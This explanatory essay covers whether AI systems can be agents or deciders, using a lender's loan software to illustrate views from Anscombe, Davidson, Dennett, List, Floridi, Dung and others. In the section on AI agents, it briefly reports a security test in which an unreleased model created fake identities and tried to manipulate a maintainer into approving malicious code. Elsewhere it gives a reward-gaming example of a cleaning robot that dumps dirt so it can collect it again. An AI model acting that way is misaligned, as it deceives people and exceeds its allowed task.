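# AI agency and the role of human deciders

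## Background: agents, predictions and decisions

In philosophy an agent is a being or system that can act, and agency is the capacity to do so. Adult humans are the undisputed example. Computer scientists have used the word for their own systems since at least 1973, according to the history of the term in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025). Software companies now sell "AI agents", programs that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser. People still dispute whether any artificial intelligence (AI) system is an agent in the philosophers' sense, and which decisions people should keep when they work alongside such programs.

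### Behaviour and action

A stone that falls from a cliff moves but does not act; gravity pulls it down. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), the philosopher Hong Yu Wong uses two kicks to distinguish action from mere behaviour. When a doctor taps a patient below the kneecap, the patient's leg kicks. The movement starts inside his body, but it is still something that happens to him. If he later kicks a ball with the same leg, that is something he does.

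When someone signs a contract and then owes money, the movement of the pen alone does not explain the debt. A person practising her signature on the same sheet makes the same marks without agreeing to anything. It also matters who signs. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes legal agency as the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A child has rights but generally cannot enter into a contract.

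Some behaviour falls between mere movement and intentional action. Ants building a nest act in a sense that a fire burning a log does not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, but a long tradition reserves a further category for what people do intentionally. Philosophers have mostly studied that category, so they have mostly asked whether a particular movement was an action. Wong points out that this question assumes that the thing that moved can act at all. Nobody doubts that a healthy adult can act, but we have to ask first whether a machine can.

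### The standard view of action

Most philosophers start from a view that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Both explain action through intentional action and tie acting intentionally to acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* gives the example of a householder who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. On Anscombe's and Davidson's account, these are two descriptions of one event. The householder meant only to turn on the light, but alerting the burglar is still something he did, because the event is intentional under at least one description.

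Anscombe's test for an intentional action is whether the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her example, a man is moving his arms up and down. When asked why, he says he is operating a pump. When asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water into a house. When asked why again, he says the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people inside. Each answer gives a description under which he acts intentionally. If he had instead replied that he was not aware of pumping water, the question would not apply to that description, and he would not have been pumping water intentionally.

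Davidson added the claim that an agent's reasons cause the action. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but this is not why he goes. Either pair of belief and desire would make the trip reasonable, but Davidson argued that the haircut is Larry's reason because that pair caused the trip. On the resulting causal theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs and desires that make sense of it from the agent's point of view also cause it in the right way. Later philosophers, especially Michael Bratman, put intentions between the desire and the movement. A person may want clean teeth and know that a dentist would clean them, and still not set off until she intends to go. Anscombe and Davidson both link action, intention and reasons, but the causal theory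 is properly Davidson's, since it is disputed whether Anscombe thought of reasons as causes.

The theory needs the words "in the right way" because a belief and a desire can cause a movement without making it intentional. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His belief and desire have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. One kind of solution requires that the movement stay sensitive to circumstances. A climber who was really letting go would move his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky. Cases like this are the most persistent difficulty for the theory, and they matter for machines too, since an internal state can trigger an output without guiding it.

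### The textbook definition in AI

Engineers needed something easier to apply. Stuart Russell and Norvig's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, from the standard textbook of the field, counts as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, which may be motors, a screen or a network connection. A percept is what the sensors deliver at one moment. The behaviour of the agent is then a function

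f : P* → A

where P* is the set of all possible sequences of percepts and A the set of available actions. The chapter's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it sucks; otherwise it moves to the other square. A table that gives the move for every possible history describes the cleaner's behaviour completely, without a word about beliefs or desires.

A performance measure ranks such functions by scoring the states the environment passes through. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected score, given its percepts so far and the knowledge its designer built in. The designer normally supplies the measure too, and can get it wrong. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for dirt collected does best by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again.

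A thermostat satisfies this definition. Michael Wooldridge describes how in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from another textbook. A sensor signals either "too cold" or "temperature OK", and two rules use these signals to turn the heating on or off. Turning the heating on can fail to warm the room, since a door may be open. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) describe the thermostat's goal as delegated, in that a person wants the room warm and the device keeps it warm. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* lists thermostats beside worms, dogs, companies and countries as agents. Its section *Agents* adds the wind and gravity, which makes gravity the agent acting on the falling stone. Poole and Mackworth call agents "purposive" only if they prefer some states of the world to others, and they treat describing something as purposive as a modelling assumption.

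On the standard philosophical view, the thermostat probably isn't an agent. It would need something like a desire for a warm room and a belief that the room is cold, and it would need to combine their contents as premises for switching on the heat, but it has only a signal and a switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most defenders of the causal theory hold that a system has beliefs and desires only if it really has the right internal states with the right content. Functional accounts of agency, which are based on how a system behaves or is organised, count systems as agents more readily.

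So the textbook definition cannot settle whether AI systems act in the philosophers' sense. Wong complains that the textbook assumes they do. But Russell and Norvig present the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They remark that one could call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2", but that doing so would hardly help us understand calculators.

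### The stages of a decision

Deciding means settling what to do. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes it as forming an intention, usually because of an earlier intention to settle a practical question. A decider is anyone or anything that settles which option to take by treating some outcomes as better than others.

A good deal of work surrounds that moment. Take a loan officer with an application on her desk. She goes through six stages:

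1. Perceiving: she reads the form, the payslips and the credit history.
2. Predicting: she estimates how likely the applicant is to default, that is, to stop repaying.
3. Valuing outcomes: she weighs the loss from a default against the interest on a good loan, and against the harm of turning away someone who would have paid.
4. Choosing: she settles on granting or refusing.
5. Carrying out: she sends the contract and the money, or the letter of refusal.
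6. Answering for the result: she explains the refusal to the applicant, or the bad loan to her manager, and takes the blame if she was careless.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) similarly divides agency into seven capacities that a system may have to different degrees: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, selecting among them, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. The list includes learning, which the six stages leave out. It does not include answering for the result, which is less a capacity of a system than a standing among people who can demand an explanation.

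Predicting and choosing are easy to confuse because both can lead to a statement about the future. Linne explains in *Intentions and Reasons for Action* that Anscombe distinguished these statements by what supports them. Evidence supports a prediction, while reasons for acting support a statement of intention. A lender who says "This applicant will probably default" needs data about similar borrowers, while one who says "I am going to refuse this applicant" needs a reason to refuse. A high risk of default is such a reason only for someone who cares about the loss. A predictor is a system that uses evidence to estimate what is or will be the case, and nobody, including the system, chooses its answers for their effects. Chai and Railton give as examples programs that recognise handwritten digits or work out the structure of proteins. People do not usually call these programs agents, since they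 take no actions beyond predicting and categorising.

### One lender, three kinds of software

The lender could buy software in one of three versions. The scoring version takes in the application and returns a probability of default, and the loan officer makes the decision and carries it out. The recommending version also displays "grant" or "refuse", which she may accept or override. The third version grants or refuses the loan and sends out the contract or letter itself, and no employee looks at the individual case.

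| Stage | Software that scores | Software that recommends | Software that grants and refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Software | Software, perhaps also the officer | Software |
| Predicting | Software | Software | Software |
| Valuing outcomes | Loan officer | Managers, through a cut-off; the officer if she reconsiders | Managers, through a cut-off |
| Choosing | Loan officer | Loan officer, with a proposal in front of her | Software, or the managers who set the rule |
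| Carrying out | Lender's staff | Lender's staff | Software |
| Answering for the result | Lender and its staff | Lender and its staff | Lender, though perhaps no one who saw the case |

The version that makes recommendations already contains a value judgement. The program needs a cut-off to turn a probability into the word "refuse", and the right cut-off depends on how much a default costs and how much a good loan earns. Someone at the lender set the cut-off, perhaps years before the application.

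The textbook definition does not distinguish the three versions. By Russell and Norvig's standard, a program that displays a number on a screen acts on its environment, so even the scoring software is an agent. Poole and Mackworth draw the boundary differently in their section *Agents Situated in Environments*, where a computer that gives advice can form a single agent with the human who supplies it with information and carries out the task. The recommending software and the loan officer would then be one agent, but that does not settle which of them decides.

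On the standard view, the difficult cell in the table is the choice in the version that grants and refuses applications. If the program only compares a score with a cut-off, it resembles the thermostat, and it is natural to say that the managers decided in advance for every applicant. This is harder to say when no one has written the rule down, as when a language model does the job.

### How a language model becomes an AI agent

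A language model is a neural network, which is a large set of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. Developers turn a language model into an AI agent in three steps.

Developers first train the network to predict text. The network guesses what comes next in a passage, and an algorithm changes its weights to make the right continuation more likely. This stage runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting model fits the description of a predictor well, because training scored its guesses against existing text without considering their possible effects.

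Models can be trained further by reinforcement learning, which judges their outputs by reward. Developers have the model produce outputs, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences, or come from automatic checks where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. Many models also learn this way to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Because the weights now depend partly on which outputs scored well, it is no longer obvious that "predictor" is the right word. Chai and Railton still describe most current systems as essentially machines for predicting tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), though with some ability to generalise to new applications.

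The last step is the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the model. It sends the model an instruction and a list of tools, such as a browser, a file store or a payment system. The model returns text that names a tool and what to do with it. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model's output marks the task as finished. Given the instruction to handle a loan application under the lender's policy, such an agent might fetch a credit report, find that a payslip is missing, write to the applicant for it, and then issue a refusal. The managers who wrote the policy did not specify those steps, and may not have specified how to weigh a missing payslip.

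The industry has no agreed definition of an AI agent. Bent reports that the AI company Anthropic calls a system an agent when the model directs its own process and use of tools, while the software firm LangChain requires only that a language model decide the control flow of an application, meaning which step the program runs next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents in terms of four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. These do not include valuing outcomes or being accountable for them. This fits how people mostly use AI agents at present. Chai and Railton observe that users set the goals, as a passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, and the system is free to choose sub-goals and plans.

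As of late 2026, AI agents do research, write software, control robots and serve customers. In software, they often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They sometimes take steps that nobody asked for. Fourie recounts a cyber-security test by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in which an unreleased Anthropic model created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code.

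### Whether an AI can decide, and whether it should

Whether the lender's software can decide is a separate question from whether it should, though the two are easily confused. The software can decide if something in it amounts to treating some outcomes as better than others and choosing an option for that reason. Otherwise it only predicts, and rules set by people determine the outcome. But the ability to decide does not settle who should. A loan officer is able to decide on her own brother's application, but a sensible lender forbids it. A thermostat very likely decides nothing, yet people let it control the heating all winter. Proof that a program is an agent would therefore not entitle it to refuse anyone a loan, and proof that it only predicts would not make it safe to send its output straight to the applicant.

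## Arguments that AI systems can be agents

Most arguments that AI systems can be agents start from the way people explain one another's behaviour. If a neighbour takes an umbrella, we say she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. We have never seen her belief or desire, but they explain what she does and help us predict what she will do next. If the same kind of explanation works for a program, the program may be an agent too.

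### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of explanation the intentional stance. Someone who takes it ascribes beliefs and desires to a system and expects the system to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett contrasted it with the physical stance and the design stance. Taking the physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Taking the design stance means relying on what its makers built it to do, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the time she set.

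A person playing against a chess program cannot follow the currents in the chip and has probably never read the code. But if she assumes that the program wants to win and knows the rules, she can predict that it will capture a queen she leaves undefended. For Dennett, this kind of predictability was enough to make something an intentional system, which he defined as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance."

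Many people object that this definition seems to make agency depend on the observer. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) keeps Dennett's test but treats passing it as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. Physicists believe in gravity on similar grounds, because it explains how things move. On List's reading, a system can be an agent before anyone has tried to explain it, and an observer can mistake something for an agent, such as a car that will not start.

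The resulting argument has three premises:

1. If the best explanation of a system's behaviour ascribes beliefs, goals and choices to it, that is good evidence that the system has them.
2. The best explanation of what some AI systems do ascribes beliefs, goals and choices to them.
3. A system that has beliefs and goals, and whose choices depend on them, is an agent.

The last premise is close to the standard view of action. Critics mostly dispute that a good explanation of a system establishes a fact about it, or deny that such explanations are needed for AI systems.

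### List's three conditions for free will

List asks whether an AI system can have free will, by which he means an ordinary capacity to choose, not a power to break the laws of nature. He sets three conditions. The system must have intentional agency, meaning that it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning that it could do more than one thing. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Judges rely on roughly these conditions when they distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. List does not require consciousness for free will, and he thinks that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought.

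In List's account of intentional agency, a belief is any state that represents how things are, and a desire is any state that represents a target or ranks outcomes. Critics doubt that language models have such states. A model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, which suggests that it only produces text that fits its input statistically. List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that training rewards a model only for predicting text well, but an accurate picture of the world helps with that, so belief-like states could arise as a by-product. He also cites a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found units inside language models that encode places and dates, and found that these representations held steady when the prompts changed. This is evidence only about beliefs, because a model could represent where cities are without preferring one outcome to another,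 and the dispute over the lender's software is about whether it has preferences.

List thinks that intentional explanation presupposes alternative possibilities. When political scientists explain a vote, they assume that the voter had several parties to choose from and picked one by comparing them in light of her preferences. Anyone who explains an AI system's behaviour in this way also assumes that it had options. People's questions about such systems often make the same assumption, as when a rejected applicant asks why the software refused her loan instead of granting it.

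A mental state causally controls an action only if the system would not have acted that way without the state, and would still have acted that way in other, similar circumstances if the state were present. List's example is a committee member who raises her arm because she intends to vote "yes".

Suppose an AI agent at the lender refuses a risky applicant, and something in it works as a goal of keeping losses low. That goal controls the refusal if the agent would have granted the loan without it, and would still have refused if the applicant had listed her payslips in a different order. The exact numbers inside the network fail this test. The agent would most likely still have refused if they had been slightly different, so they are too fine-grained to be what made the difference. Requiring the same result in similar circumstances also helps rule out some of the cases that Davidson excludes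 with the phrase "in the right way", such as his nervous climber, who might have held on to the rope on a calmer day.

List does not claim that any existing system meets all three conditions. The argument can establish what would count as choosing, but someone still has to examine a particular system to find out whether it qualifies. List adds that developers have a reason to build systems that would qualify, because people find a machine easier to understand if its actions vary with stable goals. Even if this is true, it isn't evidence that the systems developers have already built meet the conditions.

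### Mechanism and determinism

A computer program could be an agent even if it is only a mechanism, because human agents are also made of mindless parts. Dennett observed that a human body consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, and he described each as a "mindless mechanism".

List explains how a physical description of a system and a description in terms of beliefs and goals can both be true. An engineer may describe a computer as electricity flowing through microchips, as a long series of logical operations, or as a machine running a word processor. Describing the electricity does not make the word processor an illusion, just as describing a person's nerve cells firing does not make it false that she went to work because she had promised to. This answers the objection that a lower-level description rules out agency, but it does not show that a given program can truly be described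 as having beliefs and goals. A pocket calculator can also be described at several levels, but it does not want anything at any of them.

Determinism is a harder problem for List. If a program's state fixes what it does next, the program seems never to have a choice. Almost 60% of professional philosophers in a recent survey thought that free will is compatible with determinism, but some of them give up the requirement that the agent could have done otherwise. List keeps that requirement, so he cannot use their solution.

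He proposes instead that what is possible depends on the level of description. Let s be the exact state of a system down to the last logical operation, and let M be a coarser description that many exact states fit. If next(s) is what the system does from s, there are two senses in which it can perform an action a:

- given the exact state s: a = next(s)
- given the description M: a = next(s′) for at least one exact state s′ that fits M

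For example, M might be "the agent has read the application, doubts the stated income, and wants few defaults but also few lost customers". Some exact states that fit this description may lead the agent to request another payslip, and others may lead it to refuse the application. Both actions are therefore open to the agent as M describes it, even though each exact state leads to only one.

A spinning coin also has alternatives in this sense, since "spinning in the air" fits both states that end in heads and states that end in tails. The coin does not choose, because it has no goals. List's account therefore depends mostly on intentional agency, and the argument about levels shows only that determinism does not rule it out. The argument will not satisfy people who think that a free agent could have acted differently with everything about it exactly the same, but they should have the same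 doubt about humans.

List also does not require a free agent to be unpredictable. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses his drink.

### Whether the test lets in too much

One objection to Dennett's test is that it seems to count a thermostat as an agent, because we can say that it believes the room is cold, wants it warmer, and therefore chooses to switch on the heating. List answers that we should ascribe choice to a system only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. The sensor and the switch explain everything a thermostat does, so ascribing beliefs to it adds nothing to the explanation.

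List says the same about a chess computer, because we can describe it as a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. This is less convincing, because to state the rule we may have to say that the computer picks the move with the highest value, which again describes it as choosing. List concedes this difficulty in a footnote.

List's standard distinguishes between two kinds of software that the lender could use to grant and refuse loans. One program might refuse every applicant whose probability of default is above 8%. That rule explains all its refusals, and we learn nothing more by adding that the program dislikes risk. No such short rule explains the behavior of the AI agent described earlier, which noticed a missing payslip and wrote to the applicant for it. If we say that it wanted a complete file before deciding, we can also predict that it would ask for a missing bank statement.

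List says that the case for ascribing choice is strong when a system is so complex that other explanations are impractical. Complexity alone is not enough, because the intentional explanation must also succeed. Nobody can track every molecule in a storm, but ascribing desires to the storm does not help explain it. Researchers might also find a simple explanation of language models that mentions no goals. On Dennett's definition, the models might then stop being agents, whereas List could say that we had misread the evidence.

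### Companies as a precedent

List compares AI systems with companies. He and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a suitably organised group can have beliefs and desires in the functional sense, with people playing the role that electronics play in an AI system. Economists already model firms as agents that maximise profit. On List and Pettit's view, a loan applicant who complains that the bank turned her down is speaking literally.

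The philosopher Kendy Hess argued that companies act from their own "actional springs" and respond to reasons through their own procedures, rather than as puppets of other people. List thinks that organised groups can also meet his three conditions. In *Artificial agents among us*, Laukyte argues that artificial agents that meet the conditions for group agency should have legal rights similar to those of groups.

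If List and Pettit are right that a company can be an agent, then an agent need not be a living organism with a brain. The comparison with companies gives less support to the claim that AI systems are agents. A company has employees and directors who want things and understand what they are doing, so a sceptic can say that it gets its agency from them, whereas a program has no such members. List can reply that his conditions for agency concern how the whole system works, not what its parts are like, but that is what the sceptic disputes.

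### Accounts that allow degrees

List accepts that a system's agency can be rich or narrow. Other philosophers base their accounts of agency on such differences, and some do not require an agent to have beliefs or desires.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) uses three criteria for agency. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. A thermostat with two fixed rules is interactive but not adaptable, so it is not an agent. According to Figà-Talamanca's *From AI to Octopi and Back*, a self-driving car's navigation system may qualify because it receives information about an obstacle, picks a new route without asking the driver, and adjusts its behaviour to suit the task.

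Floridi and Sanders add that a system meets these criteria only relative to a level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Suppose the lender's software retrains itself every month on the latest defaults. A loan officer sees it grant an application in March and refuse an identical one in April, so for her its rules have changed. The engineer who wrote the retraining procedure sees one fixed rule that updates some stored numbers, so the software is adaptable at the officer's level but not at the engineer's. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method to identify differences between computers and human moral agents, and discusses whether designers stay responsible for a program that rewrites itself.

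Figà-Talamanca objects that the arm of an octopus meets all three criteria. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system lies in its arms. An arm itself determines where to bend when it fetches food, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Yet an arm's behaviour makes sense only as part of what the octopus is doing. Figà-Talamanca thinks that the behaviour of AI systems likewise makes sense only in relation to the people and organisations that use them.

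The example suggests that the three criteria are too easy to meet, but a part of a larger whole can still be an agent. A loan officer's refusals also make sense only as part of the lender's business, yet she is an agent. As Chai and Railton note, an organised group can consist of agents and be an agent itself.

Floridi (2023) later applied the idea to language models in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, writing that "we have liberated agency from intelligence." He contrasted ChatGPT with a sea wave, which makes a difference to the world but cannot learn to make a better one. He also held that such models understand nothing, citing ChatGPT's failure to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Current models handle such questions easily, so examples of this kind no longer support the claim that AI lacks intelligence, though his claim about agency never depended on them.

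Floridi has kept to this position. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that he considers "artificial agency" a more accurate name for the technology. He attributes its success partly to people adapting its surroundings to it. A dishwasher cleans plates without human skill because it works inside a closed box built for the purpose. The fixed fields of an online loan form similarly provide a controlled setting for the lender's software. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's notice of a later lecture, describes AI systems as acting effectively without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Anscombe and Davidson made intention central to action, so even if Floridi is right that AI is a new form of agency, it does not follow that AI acts in their sense.

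Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), includes both the thin and the demanding notions by describing agency along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: at the lowest level, a system seeks out certain states in many different situations and restores them after a disturbance. At a higher level, it represents the value of outcomes and works out which action would lead to the best one.
- Autonomy: the system starts its own behaviour and, at a higher level, relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers put in.
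- Efficacy: it affects the world without needing someone else to carry out its suggestions.
- Planning: it takes steps now for the sake of later ones, and has learned to do so.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, which on Dung's proposal means that it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for agency. A robot that picks its movements at random might need no help from anyone, but its movements would serve no purpose. He tests for goal-directedness using Dennett's approach, and like List he takes the patterns in behaviour to be real. A pocket calculator fails the test because it has no state that it keeps seeking. Chess programs and all living things, including bacteria, pass. Unlike Dennett, Dung regards passing as only the first step, and he adds four more dimensions on which systems can vary.

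One system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Often neither system meets this condition. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has very little efficacy but scores high on every other dimension.

Efficacy distinguishes the three versions of the lender's software, which the textbook definition could not do. The scoring and recommending versions lack it because a loan officer has to act on what they display. The version that sends out contracts and letters has it, to a degree that depends on whether someone supervises and corrects it. But the lender could remove most of this efficacy by disconnecting the program from the payment and mail systems, without changing the program itself. Dung is therefore partly measuring how people have connected and supervised the software.

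Dung also says that ChatGPT, as it was when he wrote, lacked autonomy because it did nothing until someone typed a prompt. List judges such systems differently, comparing them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is real even though it is dormant for part of the year. In his view, it is enough that the system makes choices while it is active, and a drone that watches a coastline for months could be active for a long time.

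### Seven capacities and five systems

Chai and Railton's seven capacities give each system a profile that shows in more detail how it differs from others. A motion-sensitive light switch responds to one stimulus in one fixed way and has hardly any agency. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand might follow the same path through the water, but only because the current carried it. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva is an agent, provided one remembers how limited it is.

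The ratings below apply their definitions to five systems: a thermostat with two fixed rules, a finished program that labels photographs, a conventional chess engine, a chatbot without tools, and a coding agent made of a language model in a scaffold.

| Capacity | Thermostat | Image classifier | Chess engine | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representing surroundings, itself and its options | Minimal: one signal, "too cold" or "OK" | Partial: rich detail about the picture, nothing about options | High but narrow: the position and every legal move | Partial: much about the world, but only through text | High: files, error messages and available tools |
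| Pursuing goals | Minimal: returns the room to a set temperature | None: labels each picture and seeks nothing further | High but narrow: spends its computing time on finding winning moves | Partial: keeps to a request through a conversation | High: tries other routes until the code works |
| Assigning expected values to behaviours | None: a rule links signal to switch | None: gives probabilities of labels, not values of actions | High: scores the positions that moves lead to | Unclear: gives probabilities to words, which need not reflect the value of outcomes | Partial: can compare approaches in writing, though this may not drive its choice |
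| Selecting and starting behaviour | Minimal: on or off, by rule | Minimal: picks the likeliest label but takes no further action | High: plays the move with the best score | Partial: settles what to write and whether to refuse | High: picks tools, edits and when to stop |
| Planning and monitoring itself | None: reacts to the present reading | None: treats each picture separately | Partial: looks many moves ahead but does not check its own methods | Partial: can draft and check a plan but not carry it out | High: divides the task into steps and tests the results |
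| Learning from feedback | None: its rules never change | None in use: training has ended | None in play: its scoring rule is fixed | Limited: takes corrections within a conversation | Partial: revises after errors, but keeps lessons only if it stores notes |
| Doing all this without outside control | Minimal: runs unattended but has little to do | Minimal: handles only what someone submits | Partial: needs no help once a game starts | Low: waits for each prompt | High: can work for hours within the access it has |

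The image classifier is far more sophisticated than the thermostat, but the thermostat is better at pursuing goals. It keeps heating until the room is warm, while the classifier takes no further action after labeling a picture. A system can therefore become much better at prediction without moving closer to agency. The chatbot and the coding agent may run on the same language model, but the coding agent is at least as strong in every row because its scaffold lets it act, see the results and try again. The chess engine and the chatbot cannot be ranked overall, because the engine is better at evaluating its options and the chatbot can represent far more than a chessboard.

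The row on expected values is the least certain. Engineers can read the scores in a chess engine's code, but nobody can tell from a language model's output alone whether the model compared outcomes or only produced text that resembles a comparison. Researchers have to run experiments to find out.

In the lender's case, the scoring software is much like the image classifier, and a cut-off adds only a simple rule like a thermostat's. A language model in a scaffold that handles the whole application is closer to the coding agent.

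A graded account of agency weakens the objection that such tests count too many things as agents. Chai and Railton can grant the thermostat a trace of agency because very little follows from a trace. But the lender either sends a refusal letter or doesn't, and anyone who has to say whether the software made that decision must still choose a threshold, which the profiles do not include.

### Goals that someone else has set

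A different objection is that AI systems pursue goals that people gave them. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium in Montreal where two speakers raised it. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agents in the philosophical sense pursue their own ends, whereas people assign AI systems theirs. Clémence Bergerot made a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which designers specify the rewards. Some philosophers go further, holding that only living things, which have to sustain themselves, can have goals of their own.

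Chai and Railton deny that taking goals from users is part of agency. Humans and other animals revise their final goals as well as their plans, which makes them more flexible. A machine could in principle do the same. Even with a fixed goal, a system can develop much of what guides its behavior. The designers of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, fixed what counted as winning, but the program developed its own way of evaluating positions by playing against itself. It played better as its designers removed human input.

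AI systems can also acquire instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help them reach an assigned goal. Fourie reads the security test with the fake identities as anecdotal evidence of this. But a system pursues an instrumental goal in order to reach the assigned one, so someone who thinks the assigned goal belongs to the user can say the same of the instrumental goal.

At the same symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whose biology and upbringing shape what they want. List similarly argues that nobody would have free will if it required control over everything that formed their character. A loan officer takes on her employer's aim of limiting defaults when she accepts the job, but refusing an applicant is still her decision.

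The loan officer can also object to the policy, bend it or resign if it strikes her as unfair. Sebo distinguishes three levels of agency. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour and some independence. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to examine those states and revise them for a reason. As the loan officer's case shows, an agent can have minimal or intentional agency even if someone else gave it its goal. The objection has more force against a claim to rational agency, but only if the system cannot question the goal. To find out whether it can, the lender would have to see what the software does when following its instructions would defeat their purpose, for instance when the policy demands a payslip from an applicant who lives on a pension.

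## Arguments that AI systems are not agents

People who deny that AI systems are agents can still accept that the systems are capable. They argue that a system's actions are not its own in the way that refusing a loan is a loan officer's own action. They disagree about what AI systems lack, so a program that fails one critic's test for agency may come close to passing another's.

### Borrowed meaning and random sampling

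*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) distinguishes two forms of intentionality, the philosophical term for being about something, whether or not anyone intends anything. When someone looks out of a window and thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought has intrinsic intentionality. It means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C has only derived intentionality, because its reading gets its meaning from the people who built it and know how to read it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it has not made a mistake about the room.

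Keshet's argument runs as follows:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to its actions can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent with both has the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
4. Language models have neither.
5. Language models therefore cannot be morally responsible.

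The first premise distinguishes someone who deceives a friend from someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure. The conclusion is about responsibility, and a system could act without being responsible. A dog that digs up a flower bed acts, though nobody morally blames it. The fourth premise makes the argument relevant to agency in general, because a system whose states meant nothing to it would have no reasons to act for.

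Part of Keshet's case for that premise concerns the way a model produces text. The network gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

It then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. T is a setting called the temperature, and lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the lender's model gives "refuse" a probability of 70% and "grant" 30% for an application. If the lender ran the same application a hundred times, the software would grant the loan about 30 times. If an engineer then lowered the temperature to 0.5, the software would grant it about 16 times, even though the network and the application were unchanged.

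Keshet's conclusion that random variation is not choice is hard to disagree with, but the random draw is only the last step. The network might have arrived at 70% by weighing a likely default against a lost customer, or by imitating the wording of similar files, and the draw would look the same either way. Always taking the most likely token would remove the randomness, but the lender still wouldn't know which of these the network had done.

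Keshet therefore also needs a claim about what happens before the draw, and takes it from John Searle. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following English instructions for handling the symbols. His answers are correct, but he understands none of them. Keshet thinks language models are in the same position, because they have learned how words relate to each other but not what they refer to. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also deny that language models are agents, but they doubt that Searle's example is a good guide at the scale of these models. They estimate that a person would need about 500 million years to do by hand the arithmetic that GPT-3, a model from 2020, needs to summarise a short essay. Few people have reliable intuitions about what such a process could understand.

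Keshet adds that models do not sample during training and that their training objective captures regularities in language rather than truth. This describes only the first stage of training. Later, reinforcement learning samples outputs from the model and scores them, sometimes for correctness.

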